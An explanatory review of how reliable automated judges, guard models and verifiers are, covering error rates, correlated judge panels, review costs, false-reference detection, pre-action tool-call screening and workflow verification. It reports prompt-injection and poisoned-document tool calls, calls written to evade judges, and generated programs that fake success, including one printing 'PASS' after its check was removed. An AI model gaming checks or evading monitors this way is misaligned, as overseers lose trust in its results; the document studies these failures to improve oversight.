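In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general language models as judges, using five kinds of prompt. Their 534 test cases covered six kinds of undesired output, such as illegal advice and malicious code, and two tests of correctness. They dropped the weaker models and prompts in stages, then ran the remaining 12 models with three prompts on the full data. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 when prompted to reason step by step.

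An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. When half of the cases are harmful, a judge scores 0.96 if it misses 4% of the harmful cases and flags 4% of the harmless ones. It also scores about 0.96 if it misses about 8% of the harmful cases and flags no harmless ones, or if it misses none and flags about 8% of the harmless ones. The judge that flags 8% of harmless cases would be far harder to use in a live service than the one that raises no false alarms.

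The 0.96 may also be a little high. It is the best of 36 results on the same data, and a single annotator wrote all the labels. The cases were single exchanges in English. Some models refused to judge harmful material or gave verdicts that software couldn't read. Biskupski and Kleber weighted their averages by the number of usable verdicts, so a missing verdict seems to have counted for less than a wrong one. A live service must still block, release or escalate a reply when it gets no usable verdict.

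When the researchers repeated each test five times, the judges' verdicts were consistent at least 95.5% of the time for every combination of model and prompt. This doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a judge can make the same mistake each time.

The researchers also tried a second-level judge, in which the same model read its first verdict and explanation and corrected any mistakes it found. Nearly every combination scored worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 in F1, and some smaller models lost more. This is good evidence against asking a model to review its own verdict, but much weaker evidence against the cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the second stage is a different kind of check.

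The study also covered four guard models: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. On average, each did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model given a simple prompt. The ShieldGemma models did about as well as guessing. Granite 3 Guardian was the best of the four and beat Qwen on four of the six kinds of undesired output.

This comparison put the guard models at a disadvantage because developers train them on a fixed list of harms, and some of the test categories, such as damage to a company's reputation, are outside those lists. The models also date from 2024, so newer ones such as HaloGuard 2.0 may do better. The results mainly show that a service with its own policy should test a guard model on that policy, since a model that scores well on its developer's categories may not do as well on others.

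### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Correctness is often easier to define than safety, but automated verifiers still make many mistakes when checking it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers that provide rewards for reinforcement learning. They took the first two rows of the table below from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and the third from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is calculated from the two error rates, assuming that half of all answers are right.

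| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| LLM verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 71% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 97% |

The rule-based checker compares the final answer with an answer key. It tends to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. The LLM verifier can in principle recognise more ways of writing an answer, but in this test it wrongly rejected more correct answers and wrongly accepted more incorrect ones than the rule-based checker did.

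AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model, a language model trained to score answers. Its two error rates depend on the score required for acceptance. A lower threshold would presumably have rejected fewer right answers and accepted more wrong ones. Its 2.0% rate of accepting wrong answers may also be too low, because the wrong answers in its test were artificial corruptions, which could be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

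Errors of this size distort any measurement that relies on the verifier. Let t be the true share of right answers, f the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The verifier then reports

measured accuracy = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

With the LLM verifier's rates, a model that gets 20% of answers right would appear to get 44%, and a model that gets 90% right would appear to get 79%. The true gap of 70 points shrinks to 35. Someone who knows both error rates can undo this:

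t = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − f − m)

Cai and colleagues apply the same correction to the rewards in reinforcement learning. It works on average if the error rates are accurate and don't depend on the answer. When f + m is close to 1, the correction divides by a number near zero, so small errors in the estimated error rates have a large effect.

A published rate can also describe a different error from the one it names. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker, of which 38.5% were right. A figure caption in the paper by Cai and colleagues calls this a false negative rate of 38%, but that term means the share of right answers that were rejected. If the checker never accepted a wrong answer, the audit result would imply a false negative rate of about 63% for a model that gets half its answers right, and about 16% for one that gets 80% right.

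Many questions have no single right answer, so a judge may check a reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. When a weak judge applied medical rubrics in one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, false positives (criteria wrongly marked as met) came to 10.3% and false negatives to 6.8%. With science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The study's researchers used a panel of frontier models as the reference, so these figures leave out any mistakes that the judge and the panel both made.

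Superficial features of a text can also sway some LLM judges.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A panel of judges seems an obvious remedy. Suppose three judges each make a mistake in 10% of cases, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the panel errs in 2.8% of cases. If the three judges always gave the same verdict, it would err in 10%. Real panels fall somewhere in between, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of where:

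effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The formula gives the number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated votes. The panel has n effective votes if c is 0 and one if c is 1. For two judges, the formula agrees with the earlier calculation for pairs of detectors.

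*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this definition to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, Kohli took the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between judges, c, was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes, which Gupta and Joshi report as about two. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/c, so even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would have only about 2.6 effective votes.

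The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

The best single judge was right on 71.8% of these items. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, the best judge varied across datasets, and Kohli could identify it only because the right answers were known. A team without labelled data might reasonably prefer a panel to a judge picked at random.

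Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Human annotators were less correlated, though, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. When the nine models instead chose the better of two replies, they again had about 2.0 effective votes. Kohli didn't test safety judgments, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

The number of effective votes doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. For example, suppose the three judges from the first example share one verdict in 39% of cases, and that verdict is wrong 10% of the time. In the other cases, they are independent. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.39, and the majority is wrong in 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 2.8% ≈ 5.6% of cases. With nine such judges, the majority would be wrong in about 4.0% of cases. Under another standard model with the same correlation,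 the majority of three judges would be wrong in about 8%. Testing a panel's majority verdicts directly is the best way to find out how it performs.

### When extra judges accept more errors

Taking a majority vote among several judges can raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer, because the vote favours the verdict that most judges would give. If 70% of judges would accept a particular wrong answer, one randomly chosen judge has a 70% chance of accepting it, but a majority vote of nine randomly chosen judges has a 90% chance. If only 30% of judges would accept it, using nine judges lowers the chance from 30% to 10%.

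The overall effect depends on the proportion of each kind of wrong answer. If 60% are the more convincing kind and 40% the less convincing kind, the share of all wrong answers accepted rises from 54% with one judge to 58% with nine.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found a similar pattern in real verdicts from eight LLM judges. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, and each vote came from a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

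Iyengar shows that extra votes make accepted answers less reliable exactly when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On MATH-500, eight extra votes per answer multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones, so they had almost no practical effect. If half of the answers were right, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%.

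Using nine votes per answer instead of one did help on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. When a system generated 64 answers and submitted one that the judges had accepted, it was right 4.8 percentage points more often with nine votes than with one. Iyengar's model had predicted a gain of 10.0 points when it used average error rates for all questions, and 4.6 when it let the rates vary between questions. Even an accurately measured average error rate can therefore be misleading.

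Error rates also depend on how verdicts are combined. Suppose a rule-based checker sends every answer it rejects to an LLM verifier, which can overturn the rejection. With the rates in the earlier table and independent errors, the share of right answers rejected would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%. But the share of wrong answers accepted would rise from 0% to 33.6%, because every wrong answer would go to the LLM verifier for the final decision.

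Cai and colleagues tried a similar appeals process while training four models on mathematics. Three of the models scored lower on average than when trained with the rule-based checker alone, and all four did worse still when trained directly with an LLM judge. The extra false acceptances may be part of the reason. The appeals were more useful for estimating how often the rule-based checker rejected right answers. When the researchers used that estimate to correct the training, all four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rule-based checker alone.

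### Stronger models and fixed checks

A check that reads only text can be used on a new model unchanged, but its error rates may differ. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The problems' original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. More capable models generally had higher rates (the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). The same pattern appeared across 10 models on a second set of programming problems.

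This is probably because a weak model's wrong program often fails straight away, while a strong model's wrong program tends to fail only in unusual cases that a short list of tests doesn't cover.

Accepted programs from strong models can still be more reliable than those from weak models. Suppose a weak model writes 10% of its programs correctly and a strong model 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. If each model writes 1,000 programs, about 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs would pass, and 31 of the strong model's 100. Wrong programs would then make up 12% of the weak model's accepted programs but only 3% of the strong model's. Someone who assumed that the tests passed 1.5% of the strong model's wrong programs, the same rate as for the weak model, would expect the strong model's share to be under 0.2%, about 20 times too low.

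Language models that check answers can have the same problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the share of wrong answers rejected by a verifier with no answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

For verifiers that give a score, changing the threshold may be part of the solution. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and the stronger Llama 3.1 70B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers would pass. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model, about the number expected by chance. The reward models had apparently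 given the stronger model's answers generally higher scores, whether they were right or wrong.

Setting the new threshold requires a sample of correct answers from the new model. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust, so its developers would have to write harder tests. These experiments all concern correctness, and a safety judge may behave differently. But a service that upgrades its main model has good reason to have people check a new sample of the judge's verdicts, even if the judge hasn't changed.

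## What output checks cost in money, delay and human review

If a person has to review every flag, that person's time usually costs far more than the check. Suppose a service produces 1,000 outputs, 1% of them bad. It pays one cent per output for a check with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and $2 for each human review of a flag. The checks cost $10. They flag 9 of the 10 bad outputs and about 49.5 of the 990 good ones, so the reviews cost 58.5 × $2 = $117. The total is $127, or about $14 for each bad output caught.

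In general,

cost per catch = R + (c + R(1 − p)f) / (pr)

where c is the price of a check, R the price of a review, p the share of outputs that are bad, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The first R pays for reviewing the bad output itself. The fraction is that catch's share of the checks and the false alarms, and it grows quickly as p falls. The table changes only the share of bad outputs.

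| Share of outputs that are bad | Caught | False alarms | Total cost | Cost per catch | Cost per catch if people review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | $112 | $124 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | $127 | $14 | $200 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | $280 | $3.11 | $20 |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | $960 | $2.13 | $4 |

When the share of harmful outputs rises from 0.1% to 1%, the total cost hardly changes but the number of catches rises tenfold. The price of the check has much less effect on the cost per catch. At 1%, a free check would reduce that cost only from $14.11 to $13.00, while halving the false positive rate would reduce it to $8.61. With the lower false positive rate, the service could pay almost six cents per check before the cost per catch returned to $14.11.

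### False references in scientific papers

Academic conferences face this problem with references that a language model has invented. The company GPTZero found some in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and conferences have begun to screen submissions automatically. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared tools for detecting such references, using 2,526 real and false examples. The real ones came from DBLP, a computer science database. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real references, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word in the title. Others were invented by language models or had appeared in published papers.

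The table shows results for some of the tools on the main set of 1,119 references. The simplest tool only looks up the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. The last column is calculated for a conference where 2% of references are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic, and where a review again costs $2.

| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Estimated model cost per 1,000 | Typical delay per reference | Cost per catch |
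|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | $0 | 1.0 s | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | $3.30 | 11.0 s | $13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | $3.00 | 7.3 s | $19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | $1.55 | 2.0 s | $50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | $0.25 | 7.4 s | $78 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | $5.61 | 9.2 s | $51 |
| bibtex-updater (rule-based) | 82.0% | 5.1% | $0 | not recorded | $8 |
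| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 with tools | 99.0% | 3.7% | not given | not given | about $6 |

The cheapest language model in the table has the highest cost per catch because it flags 70% of real references. With Sonnet 4.6, checking 1,000 references costs about $355. The model accounts for $3 of that, and the rest pays people to review 176 flags, of which 158 are false. Kim and colleagues write that a model call costs cents, but their estimates range from about 0.02 to 0.5 cents, so the model's share of the cost is smaller than their text suggests.

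They conclude that checking with a language model is worthwhile only in a narrow range of cases, where false references are common or people review the flags. If 2% of references were false, about nine in ten of Sonnet's flags would be wrong, and a conference that rejected papers because of them would mostly punish honest authors. Among suspicious papers in which 30% of references were false, about 71% of its flags would be right. Checking is also useful for authors who review their own reference lists before submission, since they can usually dismiss a false alarm quickly.

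Even a low false positive rate can lead to false flags on most papers when each paper has many references. If the rate is 5% and errors are independent, 87% of papers with 40 real references would get at least one false flag.

Letting a model search databases improved recall but increased false alarms. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Sonnet's rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater as a tool, in runs from the same date. Kim and colleagues attribute the increases to how the models used the results. They tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, even though no database lists every paper.

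The researchers tested this explanation using fixed rules instead of a model. A rule that flagged a reference if any of three databases lacked its title caught 83.5% of false references but also flagged 72.9% of real ones. Flagging a reference only when all three lacked its title reduced the share of real references flagged to 4.9%, but caught only 25.1% of false ones, because a false reference that combines a real title with the wrong authors still turns up in a search. bibtex-updater can catch such references because it also looks for contradictions between the reference and the record it finds.

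The scores for bibtex-updater are probably too high, because Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark. They treat its scores, and those of the cascade built on it, as an upper bound. The ranking depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as a false reference. If it doesn't, bibtex-updater alone does better than the cascade.

A conference could not rely on any of these false positive rates for long. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of real references, apparently because it treated papers missing from its training data as suspicious. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, with the same model name, prompt and settings. The change must have come from the hosted service, and it would have roughly doubled the reviewers' work.

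### Checks before an agent acts

A reviewer can check a suspicious reference later, but a service can only prevent a harmful command by checking it before it runs, which makes the agent wait. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) measured this delay for several verifiers that received the user's task and a proposed tool call, then allowed or blocked the call. The test had 457 malicious calls, which resulted from hidden instructions or poisoned documents, and 464 legitimate ones. The ranges below cover a Chinese version of the test and its English translation.

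| Verifier | Median delay | Malicious calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI (small text classifier) | 204 to 258 ms | 8.1% to 9.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 482 to 497 ms | 94.3% to 95.8% | 27.5% to 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 639 to 723 ms | 97.8% to 98.0% | 37.5% to 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 883 to 1,163 ms | 98.2% to 98.5% | 9.7% to 20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,023 to 1,127 ms | 93.0% to 95.4% | 3.2% to 12.3% |
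| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 2,779 to 3,001 ms | 91.9% to 92.6% | 1.9% to 6.7% |

BART-MNLI judges whether one text follows from another, and in this test it compared the task with the tool call. It added about a fifth of a second and blocked almost no malicious calls. Its threshold was probably part of the problem. Ge reports an AUC of 0.88 on the English data, which means that at some threshold, the share of malicious calls blocked must exceed the share of legitimate calls blocked by at least 51 percentage points. At the threshold tested, the gap was 8 points. A better threshold would have caught far more attacks, but with many more false alarms.

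The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model added about half a second of delay and blocked about 95% of malicious calls. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model blocked 2 to 4 percentage points more of the malicious calls, but also 8 to 10 points more of the legitimate ones. If one call in 100 were malicious, switching from Qwen to Llama would wrongly block roughly 240 to 450 more legitimate calls for each extra attack stopped.

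Neither model could realistically block calls on its own. If errors were independent, a task with ten legitimate calls would have a 3% to 4% chance of no wrongful blocks with the Qwen model and about a 1% chance with the Llama model. The two-stage cascade in the last row would raise the chance to between 50% and 83%, but its median delay in the test was nearly three seconds per call.

Much of that delay seems avoidable. The first-stage model wrote its verdict and then a sentence explaining it. When Ge limited its output to 10 tokens instead of 50, its median delay on the Chinese data fell from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds, and it still blocked 96.3% of malicious calls, compared with 96.5% before. The average delay would also be lower in a live service, because the second stage reads only the calls that the first one blocks. About half of the test calls were malicious, but nearly all live calls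 would be legitimate, and the shortened first stage would send about 30% of those to the second stage. The average delay would then be roughly 0.3 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.6 seconds.

These figures come from one author's synthetic test. GPT-4o-mini generated the calls and also served as a judge, which may have made its false positive rate look lower than it would be on real calls. The judges with reasonable false positive rates caught only 75% to 94% of malicious plugins, which do their stated job but also something harmful. On 30 calls that Ge wrote to evade detection, three of the judges caught only 50% to 63%.

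### Choosing which steps of a workflow to verify

An agent may split a large job into steps, each using the output of the one before. A service could verify every step, but the added time and expense accumulate. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several verification methods, including having a model criticise and revise its own answer, taking a majority among several answers, and having two models debate. In the worst cases, verification multiplied the time by 28.9 on an instruction-following benchmark and the cost by 53.2 on a coding benchmark. Each figure compares using a single verifier on a single output with no verification.

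These ratios are high partly because the main model was small, with 8 billion parameters, while one of the verification methods called a model with 70 billion. The proportional overhead would be lower if the main model were as large as the verifier. OpenAI estimates a much lower overhead, roughly 20%, for monitoring its agents, but its monitors do not rework each answer. In the *Sherlock* tests, spending more on verification did not reliably improve accuracy, and some verifiers made the answers worse.

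To find the steps most worth verifying, Ro and colleagues introduced errors on purpose:

1. Run the workflow normally and record the final result.
2. Pick a step and damage it, by changing its instructions, removing some of the earlier context or replacing its output with a faulty one. The three kinds of damage occur in the proportions that an earlier study found in real agent failures.
3. Run all the later steps again and measure how much worse the final result is.
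4. Average the loss over many such errors to get a vulnerability score for the step.

Across more than 100 workflows, errors in the last step did the most harm, since nothing came after it to correct them. Errors in the first step came next, because a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Among the steps in between, those that combined the most inputs were the most vulnerable. The resulting rule puts one verifier on the last step, then one on the first, and then as many as the budget allows on the middle steps with the most inputs. With the same budget, this gave more accurate results than placing verifiers at random or at even intervals.

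A second model chooses the verifier for each step. It learns to prefer the one with the highest value of

utility = gain in accuracy − λ × cost

where λ sets how much accuracy has to improve to justify a given expense.

*Sherlock* also reduces the delay by starting the next steps before the verifier finishes. If the verifier changes the output substantially, the system discards those steps and runs them again. The expected waste is (1 − m) × the cost of the steps run early, where m is the chance that the verifier leaves the output as it was. For example, if m is 0.7 and the early steps cost 6 cents, the expected waste is 1.8 cents. On average, starting early reduced the time to a verified result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark.

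The method works only for steps that the system can undo. The system can discard a draft or a calculation, but it can't take back an email or a payment, so the agent would still have to wait for the verifier before sending either one.

The full system improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no verification. Its verification cost 26.0% less than that of a competing method that searches for good workflows by trial and error, but both systems cost more than running the workflow unchecked.

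### Letting a language model write executable checks

Executable checks avoid much of this expense, since an ordinary program can test an output in a fraction of a second at almost no cost. Writing a good check is the expensive part. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses language models to write the checks. The method starts with outputs labelled as right or wrong. A language model then drafts several small sets of Python functions. Each function tests one property, such as whether the final answer agrees with the working. By default, an output passes if it satisfies every function in the set.

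The system then improves the sets step by step. It picks a promising set, and a language model examines examples of wrong outputs that the set accepted and right ones that it rejected. A second call to the model writes up to three revised sets, which the system tests on the labelled outputs. After 20 rounds, it keeps the set with the best F1 score and prefers the smaller set in a tie. To decide which set to revise next, it uses

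priority = F1 + α × exploration − β × number of functions + γ × feasibility

The exploration term favours sets that the system has rarely revised. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. This discourages sets that accept or reject nearly everything.

The final sets had only one to six functions, so a person could read them. The largest gain was on a benchmark that tests whether models call functions correctly, where the F1 score rose from 30.1 for the first draft to 85.1 for the final set. However, the researchers seem to have measured these gains on the same labelled outputs that guided the search, which would inflate them.

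In a more informative test, they took the functions they had developed on GPT-4.1's answers and applied them unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The set that had scored 85.1 now scored 49.7, no better than its first draft. Other sets held up well, and one on an instruction-following benchmark scored 79.5, compared with 81.5 on GPT-4.1's answers. A service that changes its main model would therefore have to retest such checks, as it would a probe or an LLM judge.

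The functions also helped when GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft before giving its final answer. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on the instruction-following benchmark, but by only 1.6 percentage points on the function-calling one.

These checks still use a language model when they run, because a model first has to extract the fields that the functions read, such as the final answer or the equations. This adds a model call for each output, and a correct function can still give the wrong verdict if the model extracts the wrong number.

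### Programs that pass their checks but don't work

Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, show how much a simple executable check can miss. They had language models translate scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing code that runs many calculations at once. The check accepted a translated program if it compiled, ran without crashing and didn't print a failure message.

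Of 999 translated programs, about 700 passed. Shen and colleagues then had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read those programs and their output and judge whether they did the intended work. It rejected 117 of them, or about 17%. Across the models and the two translation systems in the study, the share rejected ranged from about 9% to 29%.

The largest group, 31 programs, contained placeholder code instead of the real calculation. One of them filled its output with zeros. Another 28 gave wrong numbers, and 25 skipped their own tests. One of those 25 printed "PASS" even though the translation had removed the comparison meant to justify it.

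The repair process may have made such errors more common. When a program failed the check, the system sent it back to a language model for correction, up to nine times, and each new attempt gave a wrong program another chance to pass. If every attempt was wrong and had an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance of one passing within ten attempts would be 26%.

The figure of 117 is only an estimate, because the reviewer was a language model and could have been wrong in either direction. The reviewer also accepted none of the programs that the simple check had rejected. This is weak evidence that the simple check never rejects a good program, because the reviewer had instructions to treat any reported failure as conclusive and was therefore almost certain to agree with those rejections.

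A weak check also makes translation look cheaper than it is. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the translator, 88.7% of the new system's programs passed the simple check and 71.4% passed the stricter review. Counting only the programs that passed the stricter review raises the cost per correct program by about 24%. Comparing each program's numerical output with the original's would probably have caught many of the placeholders and wrong numbers at little extra cost.

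Shen and colleagues suggest that people first check the verdicts the reviewing model was least confident in. Only 57 of the 999 verdicts had a confidence score below 0.8. If each expert review cost $50, checking those 57 would cost $2,850, compared with about $50,000 for all 999. But LLM judges are sometimes confident and wrong, so part of the budget should go to checking a random sample of the other 942.
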